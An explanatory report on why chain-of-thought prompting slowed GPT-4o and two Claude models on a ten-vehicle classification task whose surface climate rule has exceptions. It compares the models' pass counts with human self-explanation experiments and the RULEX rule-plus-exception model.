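# Chain-of-thought prompting versus direct answering when a simple rule has exceptions

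## Rules with exceptions, and two ways to ask a model for an answer

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting asks a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers, while direct answering asks for the answer alone. CoT helps most with arithmetic, symbolic logic and other problems that take several steps, and many developers now use it by default. However, it can hurt performance on classification tasks where a simple rule gives the right label for most items, a few items break the rule, and some other detail would give the right label for every item.

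A list of ten vehicles has this structure. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, gave language models 240 such lists and asked them to put each vehicle into Class A or Class B. Six rows from their sample list look like this:

| License plate | Descriptor | Transmission | Seat covers | Doors | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A23BCD | Drives on glaciers | Manual | Cloth | Two | A |
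| B34EFG | Made in Norway | Automatic | Vinyl | Two | A |
| D56KLM | Drives in jungles | Manual | Vinyl | Four | A |
| F78QRS | Heavily insulated | Manual | Vinyl | Four | B |
| G89TUV | Made in Africa | Manual | Cloth | Four | B |
| K23CDE | Used on safaris | Automatic | Vinyl | Two | B |

The descriptor suggests a cold or a warm climate. The rule "cold means A, warm means B" is right for eight of the ten vehicles. It is a surface rule, a simple generalisation that is based on an easily described feature and holds for most items but not all. The jungle vehicle in Class A and the heavily insulated one in Class B are exceptions, items whose correct label contradicts the surface rule. Transmission, seat covers and doors are unrelated to the class. The license plate is an identifying feature. No two vehicles share one, so anyone who has seen a plate together with its class can classify that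 vehicle correctly later. The plate doesn't help anyone who hasn't seen it with its class, since nothing in the string D56KLM indicates Class A.

Psychologists studied such categories in people long before anyone tried them on language models. *Learning exceptions to the rule in human and model via hippocampal encoding* (Heffernan, Schlichting and Mack, 2021) gives the everyday example that birds fly but kiwis do not. The vehicles come from *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013), in which human participants sorted them into "Dax" and "Kez". In that study, a unique colour served the same purpose as the license plate.

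The model sees one vehicle at a time, answers, and is then told the correct class. A pass is one run through the same ten vehicles, in an order that changes each time. The task ends when the model completes a pass without error, or after fifteen passes. Plotting accuracy against the number of passes gives a learning curve.

### The two prompts

Both prompts contain the same description of the vehicle and the same question about its class. They differ in how they end:

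| Direct answering | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|
| "Only answer with 'A' or 'B'." | "Let's think step by step and answer with either 'A' or 'B'." A further sentence invites the model to guess if unsure and to explain its reasoning. |

Liu and colleagues added the extra sentence because models sometimes refused to answer on the grounds that they had too little information. They also capped replies at 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) for direct answering and 1,000 for CoT. A model answering directly therefore had no room to write out its reasoning, even if it tended to.

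The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed from one vehicle to the next, and the model learns about the vehicles only from the text it receives. This is called in-context learning. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as inferring a task from a small number of demonstrations, which are solved examples placed in the prompt. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls a prompt zero-shot if it has no demonstrations, one-shot if it has one, and few-shot if it has several.

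The vehicle task does not quite fit this scheme, because its demonstrations accumulate. Every earlier vehicle stays in the context (the text available to the model), together with the model's guess and the correction. Liu and colleagues call their direct prompt zero-shot, but that is true only for the first vehicle. By the eleventh question, the context holds ten solved examples, including the vehicle being asked about, so from then on the task requires no generalising.

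### How a rationale enters the context

A language model produces text token by token, and each new token depends on everything before it. Reasoning that the model has just written is, for this purpose, no different from text that the user supplied. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) puts this formally. Let x be the input, here the earlier vehicles with their feedback and the new question. Let δ be the instruction to reason, c the reasoning and y the answer. The model first draws the reasoning, then the answer:

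c ~ p(c | x, δ), then y ~ p(y | x, δ, c)

Under direct answering there is no chain of thought c, and the answer y depends on the input and the instruction to be brief. If the model justifies its answer after stating it, as *Post-Reasoning* proposes, the justification cannot affect that answer.

The term x appears on both lines, so a model that reasons still has access to the earlier entry with the matching plate. But its rationale, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, now comes between the question and the answer. In one transcript printed by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, had reached the second vehicle of a list, one that drives in jungles. It went through the descriptor, the transmission, the seat covers and the doors, suggested that Class A might stand for heavy commercial vehicles, noted that a glacier vehicle had turned out to be in Class A,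 and guessed A. The correct class was B. The rationale never mentions the plate, which is not a mistake on a first pass, because the plate has not occurred before. However, the text just before the answer was several sentences about climate and commercial use.

Earlier rationales also stay in the conversation. Under Liu and colleagues' token limits, ten direct answers add at most 100 tokens to the context, while ten CoT answers can add 10,000. A model on its second pass with CoT may therefore have to find an old correction in a much longer text. An effect of CoT on this task could come from either the rationale the model has just written or the earlier ones still in its context.

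Newer systems often reason without being asked. A reasoning model is one trained to produce long reasoning before it answers. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how such a model writes a reasoning trace until it produces a marker that ends the thinking, then gives a final response based on both the query and the trace. The formula above still applies, except that nobody needs to supply δ.

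Because of how a model generates text, its answer can depend on its rationale. The usual way to measure how strongly is to swap the rationale for another. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), a study of models that reason before choosing a movement, substituting other reasoning cut the navigation score (F1, which combines precision and recall) from 72.14% to 11.84%. A second intervention, designed to rule out copying of phrases such as "turn right", caused a similar drop. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another, in 396 mismatched pairs. The borrowed reasoning substantially affected the model's choice, but less so where the model already strongly preferred an action. None of these models was sorting vehicles, but the results make it plausible that a paragraph about cold climates can pull an answer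 towards the climate rule, more so when the model has no firm answer yet.

### Three strategies and their ideal scores

A learner can handle the vehicle list in three obvious ways. It can apply the surface rule to every item. It can use lookup, finding the same item earlier in the context and repeating its label. Or it can apply the surface rule except to items it remembers as exceptions, a strategy this report calls rule plus exceptions.

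All three have counterparts in the psychology of human categorisation. Early theories held that people form simple logical rules. Later ones, known as exemplar models, held that people store individual cases and compare new objects with them. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1998), in *A rule-plus-exception model for classifying objects in continuous-dimension spaces*, defend a compromise called RULEX, in which a person adopts an imperfect rule about a single feature and then memorises the occasional object that breaks it. For the vehicles, the person would have to remember only one rule and two exceptions instead of ten separate facts.

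Lookup takes more storage, but a language model already has the whole history in its context. The retrieval can also be very simple. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a mechanism that completes repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the model predicts B the next time A appears. This takes two layers of attention, the operation by which one position in a text draws information from earlier ones. The first layer marks B's position with the identity of the preceding token, A. When A appears again, the second layer finds that mark and retrieves B. A network with only two attention layers, trained on pairs of items and labels, is enough to study the mechanism. A license plate spans several tokens and its class appears some lines later, possibly after a wrong guess, so a large model presumably needs something more elaborate, but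 no part of the operation requires written steps.

With two exceptions in ten, the ideal scores are easy to work out:

| Strategy | First pass | Second pass onwards | First perfect pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface rule only | 80% | 80% | Never |
| Lookup only | 50% | 100% | Second pass |
| Rule plus exceptions | 80% | 100% | Second pass |

On the first pass every vehicle is new, so a learner that relies on lookup has to guess. Guessing gets five of the ten vehicles right on average, and all ten right with a probability of 1 in 1,024. The 80% for the surface rule assumes that the learner already knows the rule. The names "Class A" and "Class B" don't indicate a climate, so the learner has to work out from the feedback which climate goes with which class. If the first vehicle is an exception, the learner will start with the rule reversed. Real first-pass scores for the surface rule should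 therefore be somewhat below 80%.

From the second pass on, a learner has feedback on every vehicle, and lookup and rule-plus-exceptions both reach 100%. A learner that uses only the surface rule makes the same two errors on every pass, so it never completes a perfect pass.

The surface rule looks slightly better if we count total correct answers. After n passes, the surface rule has produced 8n correct answers, lookup 10n − 5, and rule plus exceptions 10n − 2. The surface rule leads lookup 16 to 15 after two passes but trails 24 to 25 after three, so someone who will see each item only once or twice has little reason to prefer lookup.

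The number of passes a learner needs to get a perfect one is a much harsher measure than accuracy. Suppose a learner uses lookup a little carelessly and gets each vehicle right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Its chance of a perfect pass is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so once it has a real chance of a perfect pass, it will usually finish within a pass or two. A learner that strictly follows the rule is only fifteen percentage points less accurate, but it will never finish.

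The strategy of learning a rule plus its exceptions also depends on the exceptions staying the same. Williams and colleagues switched a randomly chosen pair of climate descriptors in every pass, so a vehicle that obeyed the rule in one pass could break it in the next. A participant who had memorised two exceptions would then run into new ones, and could reliably get a perfect score only by using the colours.

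### Telling the strategies apart

These strategies are idealised, and a model need not follow any of them consistently. The way of asking doesn't necessarily determine the strategy either, since a model can apply a rule silently or write out a search for a matching plate. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, found both tendencies in models that wrote no rationale. They showed a model three combinations of two features, AX and AW with one label and BW with another, and then tested it on BX. A learner that uses the rule that the first feature decides the label will give BX the same label as BW. A learner that compares whole examples will favour neither label, because BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW. Small transformers trained from scratch on artificial data were evenly split, as comparison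 with examples predicts. A language model with 70 billion weights partly favoured the rule, but this preference weakened in smaller models and was almost absent at one billion. BX was always a new item, so the result is more relevant to the first pass through the vehicles than to later ones, where an exact match exists. It is still evidence against assuming that direct answering is inherently lookup.

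We must therefore infer what a model does from its scores and the text it writes. Average scores can mislead. A mean of 80% might come from a model that misses the two exceptions on every list, or from one that gets half the lists entirely right and scores 60% on the rest, so it is more informative to know which vehicles a model gets wrong than how many. Nosofsky and Palmeri note that people's averaged answers also often blend quite different individual strategies.

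The rationale is the other source of evidence, and it also needs careful interpretation. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the role of reasoning tokens in producing the answer from the English meaning a reader finds in them. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), removing the rationale changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 model-dataset pairs. Yet on a task about spotting anachronisms, replacing it with an incorrect one changed more than half of the answers in every model. So a model may not need its rationale to reach an answer, but may still change that answer when given an incorrect rationale. A rationale that focuses on climate is evidence that the model is using the surface rule, though weaker evidence than errors on exactly the two exceptions.

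One way to test such an interpretation is to add a steering prompt, an instruction that tells the model which feature or method to use, such as checking whether the license plate has appeared before. If a model that reached 80% accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting then classifies every vehicle correctly, it was already able to look up plates but wasn't doing so.

GPT-4o levelled off at about 80% when Liu and colleagues asked it to reason, but reached a perfect score by the third pass when it answered directly. Taken alone, this result favours direct answering, but a model that relies on looking up labels has no entry for a new vehicle and will repeat any label that was wrong. The question is then which strategy each way of asking brings out in a model, and which tasks that strategy suits.

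## People asked to explain: the 2013 experiments on rules with exceptions

People usually learn better when they explain the material as they study it, which psychologists call the self-explanation effect. Students who explain a physics solution or a biology text, even just to themselves, learn more than students who reread it, and they gain most on problems that go beyond what they studied. The experiments in which explaining hurt learning began as an attempt to find out why it usually helps.

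Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, taught people to tell apart two kinds of alien robot, "glorps" and "drents", from eight examples. Body shape gave the right answer for six of the eight, since three of the four glorps were square and three of the four drents were round. The feet gave the right answer for all eight, but less obviously. Every robot had feet of a different shape, and a person had to notice that the glorps' feet were all pointy and the drents' all flat. In each of three experiments, half the participants explained why robots might be of their kind, while the other half did something else with the same robots. The number who reported the foot rule afterwards was:

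| What the comparison group did | People per group | Foot rule, explaining | Foot rule, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described each robot | 75 | 26 | 6 |
| Thought aloud | 120 | 48 | 16 |
| Studied freely | 60 | 17 | 8 |

Explaining did not make people more likely to find some kind of rule. In the first experiment, 40 explainers and 46 describers named either the feet or the body shape, but most of the describers settled for body shape. The describers mentioned feet more often than the explainers did. They also recognised the six typical robots better in a later memory test, which suggests that describing works better for learning the details of individual items.

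Williams and Lombrozo explain these results using a family of theories from the philosophy of science, which hold that to explain something is to show that it is an instance of a general pattern. For example, saying that Bob has a cold because he caught a germ from someone places his cold under the pattern that germs passed between people cause illness. Philosophers call this subsumption, and some add that an explanation is better the more observations it covers with a single pattern. If people expect this of an explanation, someone explaining why a robot is a glorp will look for a pattern that covers that robot and will be dissatisfied with one that leaves other robots out. Body shape leaves out two of the eight robots, so the explainer keeps looking and is more likely to find the pattern in their feet.

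The same account implies that explaining should sometimes hurt. When the only broad pattern is imperfect, a person looking for one may adopt it anyway or keep searching for a better one, and either way will neglect the individual items. Williams and Lombrozo made this prediction in 2010, but they could not test it with their robots, which always followed a rule without exceptions.

### Ten vehicles, with and without exceptions

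In their vehicle experiment, Williams and colleagues tested 240 students and other members of the Berkeley community, and removed that rule for half of them. One half saw a reliable pattern, in which all five "Daxes" suited a cold climate and all five "Kezes" a warm one. The other half saw a misleading pattern, with two exceptions among the ten vehicles. In both versions, each vehicle had its own colour, which always went with the same category.

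A participant had up to ten seconds to classify a vehicle, saw the correct category for two seconds, and then studied the labelled vehicle for seven. The groups also differed in what they did during those seven seconds. Some participants read the instruction "Explain why this item might be a Dax" and explained out loud. The rest read that the item was a Dax, with a reminder to say aloud whatever they were thinking. Those who explained therefore already knew the label, whereas a language model under chain-of-thought prompting reasons before it answers. Participants repeated the ten vehicles until they classified all of them correctly in one pass, which the study calls a block, or had completed fifteen blocks.

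The comparison group thought aloud for the same length of time and about the same vehicles as the explainers. This matters because earlier research had found that putting thoughts into words can itself interfere with some kinds of learning. If the comparison group had been silent, worse performance by the explainers could have come from either explaining or simply talking. Since both groups talked, any such difference had to come from explaining.

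The explainers did do worse with the misleading pattern, where 52% never managed a perfect block, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The explainers also took longer on average to reach one (d = 0.38, where d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation). With the reliable pattern, the explainers tended to learn faster (d = 0.26), but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). The effect of explaining depended on the type of pattern, and this interaction was statistically significant, F(1, 236) = 6.3, p < 0.05, partial eta squared = 0.03. The interaction accounted for about 3% of the variation in learning time that remained after setting aside the other factors.

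By these measures the effect is modest. The fifteen-block limit probably makes it look smaller than it is, since about half of the explainers with the misleading pattern reached the limit and might have needed many more blocks. The groups also overlapped, since nearly half of the explainers learned all ten vehicles and a quarter of the people who only thought aloud did not.

After the learning phase, Williams and colleagues showed participants single features, such as "blue" or "heavily insulated", and asked which category a vehicle with that feature would belong to. Explainers made fewer errors than the other group on climate features (d = 0.40) but more on colours (d = 0.31). Participants then classified ten conflict items, in which the colour pointed to one category and the climate feature to the other. Explainers followed the climate feature more often, F(1, 236) = 13.43, p < 0.001. Finally,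 participants typed any differences they had noticed between Daxes and Kezes. More of the explainers than of the other group mentioned climate, and fewer mentioned colour.

All of these differences also appeared, separately, among people who had seen the reliable pattern, so explaining drew people towards the climate and away from the colours whether or not there were exceptions. Knowing less about the colours did no harm when the climate always gave the right answer, but when it failed for two vehicles in every block, people needed the colours to get those two right. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the harm and the usual benefit of explaining have a common source.

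Williams and colleagues recorded what participants said, but a computer error destroyed all but a handful of the recordings, so the experiment lacks the transcripts that a study of language models would have. We therefore don't know how many explainers talked about climates, or how many people in the other group explained things without being told to. Some probably did, since 23 of the 60 people in the comparison group of the robot experiment with free study said afterwards that they had been trying to explain the categories. Spontaneous explaining would make the two groups more alike, so the true effect of explaining may be larger than the measured one.

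### Predicting who gives to charity

Another possible objection is that the instruction to explain was a hint. Asking why a vehicle is a Dax seems to imply that there is a reason, and that alone might lead a participant to look for a pattern. In a 2011 conference paper, *Explaining drives the discovery of real and illusory patterns*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder addressed this by telling the comparison group in advance that they would have to explain later. Both groups then had the same grounds for expecting an explanation to exist, but only one explained while learning.

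The second experiment of 2013 used the same design with 164 new participants. They learned whether each of ten fictional people rarely or frequently gave to charity. Each description included a photograph, a name, an age, a personality trait, a college subject and a region. The photograph and name identified the person, while the subject and region were irrelevant. Age and personality each formed a pattern. For example, younger people and outgoing people rarely gave, while older people and reserved people gave frequently. The directions were reversed for some participants. Everyone went through the ten people five times, with ten seconds to make each guess and ten to study the answer. Williams and colleagues counted errors over all five blocks instead of continuing until a participant completed a block without errors.

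When both patterns held without exception, explaining made no noticeable difference (d = 0.08). When each pattern had two exceptions, explainers made more errors than the comparison group (d = 0.54). The interaction was again significant and small, F(1, 160) = 4.63, p < 0.05.

Explainers made significantly more errors on the exceptions. The gap was significant by the second block and still significant in the fifth, even though participants had by then seen every correct answer four times. Explainers also did slightly worse on people who fitted both patterns, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The direct test of whether explaining hurt more on exceptions than on the other people fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). The extra errors therefore appear to have been concentrated on the exceptions, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the overall increase.

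Explainers did not do better on the people who fitted the patterns, even though they were supposedly concentrating on patterns. Williams and colleagues speculate that they switched between age and personality whenever one of them failed. The materials made this tempting because two people broke the age pattern and two others broke the personality pattern, so each rule correctly covered the exceptions to the other. A participant who gave up on age after a surprising answer and turned to personality would get that person right next time, but would then face two new exceptions. Either rule alone is right for eight people in ten, and switching between them does not improve on that unless the learner also remembers which person needs which rule.

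The effect was less persistent in the earlier conference paper, where 188 participants saw only one pattern, personality, over four blocks. In the first two blocks, explainers who saw the misleading version made marginally more errors on the exceptions (p = 0.085). The difference shrank with further practice, and tests after learning showed no significant effect of explaining. In 2013 the impairment persisted through five blocks of a harder task with two patterns to choose from. Whether feedback eventually corrects the mistake therefore seems to depend on the material, and perhaps on how many tempting rules it contains.

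### Why exceptions bother an explainer

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that explaining works by making people try harder or pay closer attention, because more effort should help with both kinds of pattern, or at least not hurt with either. The wording of the prompts does not account for the results either. Participants had to explain why one particular vehicle was a Dax or why one particular person gave to charity, which, if anything, directs them to the details of that case. Williams and colleagues conclude that asking "why?" by itself leads people to patterns. They think people may well use verbal reasoning, comparison or deliberate rule-testing when they explain, but do so to find a broad pattern.

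Other findings fit this view. Williams and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment by Needham and Begg, in which people who explained the solutions to riddle-like problems did better on analogous new problems than people who memorised the solutions, but remembered the original examples less well. The tendency is already present in five-year-olds, 114 of whom were asked either to explain or to report what they observed in *Explaining Constrains Causal Learning in Childhood*, by Walker, Lombrozo and colleagues. The explainers were more likely to favour a hypothesis that accounted for more of the observations and, in a separate study, one that agreed with what they already knew. The second preference matters for the vehicles because anyone who knows what a glacier is already has part of the climate rule, but has no prior beliefs about which colours are Daxes. Brockbank and Walker (2022), in *Explanation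 impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*, conclude that explaining affects how people come up with hypotheses, which also fits a theory about search.

It is less clear what an explainer finds wrong with a rule that has exceptions. The rule predicts badly in some cases and is also untidy, and these two faults normally occur together. Kon and Lombrozo, in *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*, separated them by inventing exceptions that people could predict.

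Their participants studied eight creatures, four of which ate flies and four of which ate crabs. The direction of the snout, up or down, predicted diet for all eight. Habitat was easier to notice but predicted diet for only six. Most fly-eaters lived on land and most crab-eaters lived under water. For some participants, the two exceptions to the habitat rule had nothing in common. For the others, both exceptions were newborns, green and pictured in a nest with eggs. These participants could predict every creature's diet from habitat plus the qualification "unless it is a newborn". If explainers only care about correct prediction, they should stop looking once they find that rule. If they want one simple pattern that covers every case, they should keep looking and discover the snout rule.

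Across both kinds of exception, explainers reported the snout rule more often than people who wrote down their thoughts (p = 0.03, with 319 participants after exclusions). The kind of exception did not significantly alter this advantage. Kon and Lombrozo take this to support the second possibility, that explainers want a unified pattern and not just accurate predictions. When they analyzed the two kinds separately, however, the advantage was significant for participants who saw arbitrary exceptions but not for those who saw newborns (p = 0.17). Participants who saw newborns also thought less badly of the habitat rule. On a seven-point scale, they rated the snout rule 1.22 points above the habitat rule as an explanation, compared with 2.39 points for participants who saw arbitrary exceptions.

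A second experiment made prediction more important by having participants guess each creature's food before learning the answer. Exceptions were easier to classify when they were newborns. Among participants who had found the habitat rule but not the snout rule, those with newborn exceptions classified an average of 1.39 of the two exceptions correctly on their second time through, compared with 0.53 for those with arbitrary ones. As before, explaining increased reports of the snout rule overall (p = 0.05), but not significantly among participants who saw newborns (p = 0.10). The overall effect disappeared when Kon and Lombrozo included the 61 of 164 people they had excluded for failing attention and memory checks.

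Predictable exceptions did not clearly stop explainers from looking for something better, but the data can't rule out some effect. Kon and Lombrozo acknowledge this and call for a larger sample. If their interpretation is right, it explains why a unique colour appeals so little to explainers. The colours allow perfect prediction, but "it is a Dax because it is blue" doesn't fit the blue vehicle into a pattern that includes any other vehicle.

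### A formal model of rules and remembered exceptions

People can of course learn that birds fly and also that kiwis don't. With the RULEX model, Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994), in *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*, propose one procedure by which they might. Navarro (2005), in *Analyzing the RULEX Model of Category Learning*, describes it as a series of searches:

1. The learner looks for a perfect rule based on one feature, and drops any candidate as soon as it gives a wrong answer.
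2. If every feature fails, the learner looks for a fairly good rule. This can be an imperfect rule about one feature or a rule that combines two, and chance decides which type comes first.
3. Once a rule has done well enough for long enough, the learner adopts it for good and begins to store exceptions.

Palmeri and Nosofsky (1993), in *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning*, give the usual settings for the trial period of an imperfect rule. The learner keeps the rule for at least as many trials as there are items. After that, the learner keeps it only while its accuracy is above a lax criterion of about 60%. After twice as many trials as there are items, the learner adopts the rule permanently if its accuracy is above a stricter criterion. With ten vehicles, the learner decides after about two passes, or 20 trials. By then the climate rule will have been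 right about 16 times, which is enough if the strict criterion is, say, 70%.

From then on, whenever the rule gives a wrong answer, the learner stores the item as an exception with probability

P(store) = σγᵐ

Here σ is the basic chance of storing an exception, m is the number of exceptions already stored, and γ reflects the limits of memory. If σ and γ are both 0.5, the learner has a 50% chance of storing the first exception on each encounter, a 25% chance of storing the second, and about a 3% chance of storing the fifth. To classify an item, the learner checks the stored exceptions before the rule. A learner whose rule has errors can therefore still classify every item correctly if the exceptions are few and stay the same.

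The exceptions in the charity task were few and stayed the same, but in the vehicle experiment they changed at random from block to block. Suppose a learner knows the climate rule from the start, stores every exception at the first encounter and never forgets one. This learner would still need about five blocks on average to get a perfect block, because until then each block would contain at least one vehicle that was an exception for the first time. A learner who memorised ten colours could get a perfect block in two. With a realistic memory, the first strategy gets much worse, since each stored exception makes the next one harder to store. The vehicle task was therefore unusually hard for anyone who started from the rule.

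Under RULEX, explaining could cause harm in two ways. People who explain might demand more of a rule before adopting it, and so spend longer in the search stages, when learners store no exceptions. Kon and Lombrozo propose something similar: people who explain are quicker to reject a working hypothesis when they meet an exception. Alternatively, people who explain might adopt the climate rule as readily as anyone else but store fewer exceptions to it, which would correspond to a lower σ. Williams and colleagues did not fit the model to their data, and their results are compatible with both explanations.

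RULEX does not describe everyone. Palmeri and Nosofsky taught 227 students to sort drawings of rocket ships into two categories that no simple rule could separate, then looked at how each student classified seven new ships. Three patterns of answers stood out. Two matched rules about a single feature, as RULEX predicts. The third matched a strategy of comparing new ships with remembered ones, and RULEX greatly underestimated how many students would show it. A rival model based entirely on stored examples had the opposite problem. Yet both models fitted the students' *average* answers almost perfectly. When asked afterwards, some students said they had used simple rules, and others said they had memorised the ships.

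Nobody had told these students to explain anything, so some people use a rule and others memorise even without that instruction. Explaining may only raise the share of people who rely on a rule, without giving anyone a new strategy. That would also account for the quarter of participants who thought aloud about the vehicles and still never learned them all.

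## The vehicle task given to language models, pass by pass

Liu and colleagues chose the vehicle task because explaining had made people worse at it. They reasoned that such a task should also cause trouble for a language model if the harm comes from the structure of the task or the limits of language, rather than from a purely human weakness such as a small working memory. The vehicle task seemed to meet this condition, because people who explain look for a general rule, and a model that reasons in words might do the same. The study first appeared in 2024, and then in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

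### How the lists were made and run

To make a list, they first assigned each of ten vehicles to a cold or a warm climate, which determined its class. They then gave each vehicle a descriptor that suited its climate, but flipped the descriptor 20% of the time, so a cold-climate vehicle could be described as driving in jungles. They also added a random license plate and three irrelevant features. The 240 lists contain 2,400 vehicles.

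The meaning of "20% of the time" is somewhat unclear. The sample list has exactly two exceptions, one in each class, as if two descriptors had been swapped. But the phrase could also mean that each vehicle had an independent 20% chance of a flip. The number of exceptions would then vary, and about 11% of the lists (0.8¹⁰), or about 26 of the 240, would have none. A learner could complete those lists with the climate rule alone. Under either reading, the rule would be right for 80% of vehicles on average.

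After each answer, the model received short feedback, such as "Your answer is incorrect! The vehicle is in class B." Passes were capped at fifteen, so a model that never completed a perfect pass answered 150 questions about the same ten vehicles. The prompts and token limits were those given earlier. The temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, was zero, so the model always chose the most probable token.

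Liu and colleagues ran the task on GPT-4o and two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. They left out others, including Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, because those models could not handle such long conversations well enough. The three tested models date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model. The results therefore concern prompted reasoning in models that their makers have long since replaced.

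### How many passes the models needed

All three models took much longer to learn the lists when they reasoned first:

| Model | Mean passes, direct | Mean passes, CoT | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 | 331% | < 0.0001 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 | 178% | < 0.0001 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 | 129% | < 0.05 |

Each percentage is the number of extra passes needed with CoT divided by the number needed with direct answering. For GPT-4o, CoT raised the number of passes from 2.9 to 12.5, an increase of 9.6, and 9.6 / 2.9 = 3.31, or 331%. A 331% increase means GPT-4o needed 4.31 times as many passes with CoT.

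The p-value for Opus is puzzlingly high. Scores can only range from 1 to 15, so with 240 lists, a conventional t-test on a gap of 3.1 passes would give a p-value well below 0.0001, however widely the scores were spread. Liu and colleagues may have tested Opus on fewer lists, used a different test or reported a looser threshold.

The fifteen-pass cap makes the averages harder to interpret. If the model had not learned a list by then, nobody knows how many more passes it would have taken. Liu and colleagues don't say how they counted such lists, but the obvious choice is to count them as fifteen. This is consistent with one of their follow-up runs, in which GPT-4o completed 11 of 30 lists with a modified CoT prompt and the reported mean was 10.47 passes. We would get that mean if the other 19 lists counted as fifteen and the 11 averaged between two and three passes.

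On this assumption, GPT-4o would have needed at least 12.5 passes without a cap, so the 331% increase is also a minimum. With the cap at 15 passes, the increase could not have exceeded (15 − 2.9) / 2.9, or 417%, even if GPT-4o had failed every list with CoT. With a cap of thirty, the same behaviour could have produced a much larger figure. The 331% therefore describes this experiment and is not a general rate at which CoT slows learning.

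The cap also means that very different results can have the same average. If GPT-4o learned a fifth of the lists in 2.5 passes on average and never learned the rest, the mean would be 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 15 = 12.5. It would also be 12.5 if the model learned half the lists in ten passes and never learned the other half. In the first case, CoT either does no harm or blocks learning completely, while in the second it often only delays learning.

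We can at least set limits on the failure rates. A perfect first pass is very unlikely, so we assume that a completed list takes at least two passes. Then GPT-4o with CoT failed at most (12.5 − 2) / (15 − 2), or 81%, of the lists and learned at least 19%, about 46 lists. By the same calculation, the maximum failure rate is 34% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27% for Claude 3 Opus, so both learned at least about two thirds of the lists perfectly with CoT. CoT slowed them down, but only GPT-4o can have got stuck on most lists. This matters because GPT-4o is also the only model whose pass-by-pass progress Liu and colleagues published.

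### GPT-4o's two learning curves

On the first pass, GPT-4o classified more vehicles correctly with CoT than without it. We would expect this if direct answering relies on lookup, because a model answering directly has nothing to look up yet, while one that reasons can start to generalise after one or two corrections. Liu and colleagues point out that a tendency to look for general rules helps here, and that neither prompting method is always better.

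Direct answering then quickly overtook CoT, and GPT-4o consistently reached a perfect score on the second or third pass. A model that looked up every answer correctly would always reach it on the second. If every list took two or three passes, a mean of 2.9 implies that only about one in ten took two. On the second pass through the other lists, GPT-4o got at least one vehicle wrong even though the context contained its license plate and correct class.

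The model's own wrong guesses could explain this. If it guesses on the first pass, the first letter after the plate is wrong for about half of the vehicles, and the correct letter appears only in the verdict. A model that looks up the plate and copies the wrong letter will repeat its error. By the third pass, most plates also have a correct answer after them. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation. The Claude models, with means of 2.3 and 2.4, came closer to flawless lookup.

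With CoT, GPT-4o needed four or five passes to get about eight of the ten vehicles right, and then stopped improving. A learner that used only the surface rule, climate, would ideally also score 80%, but it should reach that score by the second pass. One pass through the ten labelled vehicles, eight of which fit the rule, is enough to show which climate belongs to which class. GPT-4o took two or three passes longer, so it did worse in the early passes than if it had followed the climate rule.

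With CoT, the model also fell far short of a learner that combines the rule with remembered exceptions, which would make no errors from the second pass on. The model had plenty of feedback, since by the fifteenth pass the context contained fourteen verdicts on each vehicle. It answered an average of 125 questions per list with CoT and 29 when answering directly, yet it learned less with CoT.

Liu and colleagues think CoT biased the model towards a rule that seemed to generalise, and led it to give too little weight to the parts of the context that contained the correct answers. Their main evidence is the plateau at 80%.

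### What a plateau at 80% can mean

A score of eight out of ten fits the surface rule, but it doesn't prove that a model used that rule. A model could also score 80% by looking up six vehicles correctly and guessing the other four, with half of the guesses right. Or it could have a one in five chance of making an error on any vehicle. In neither case would its errors depend on the climate.

The mean number of passes helps to rule out some of these possibilities. A model that gets each vehicle right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, has a perfect pass with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. That is a small chance, but the model gets it again on every pass. If it starts on the second pass, the model will complete about 80% of the lists before the cap, after a mean of about 8 passes with unfinished lists counted as fifteen. The different learners compare as follows:

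| Learner | Accuracy once it levels off | Mean passes, with a cap of fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup, or rule plus exceptions | 100% | 2 |
| Surface rule only, two exceptions per list | 80% | 15 |
| Random slips on one vehicle in five | 80% | About 8 |
| GPT-4o, direct answering | 100% | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o, CoT | About 80% | 12.5 |

GPT-4o's 12.5 lies between the figures for random slips and strict rule-following. Allowing for its slow start would raise the figure for random slips to about 10, which is still too low. If the number of exceptions varied from list to list, strict rule-following would give about 13.6 instead of 15, because the model would complete any list that had no exceptions, but 13.6 is still too high. GPT-4o's errors were therefore more persistent than random slips would be, but it can't have followed the surface rule strictly on every list.

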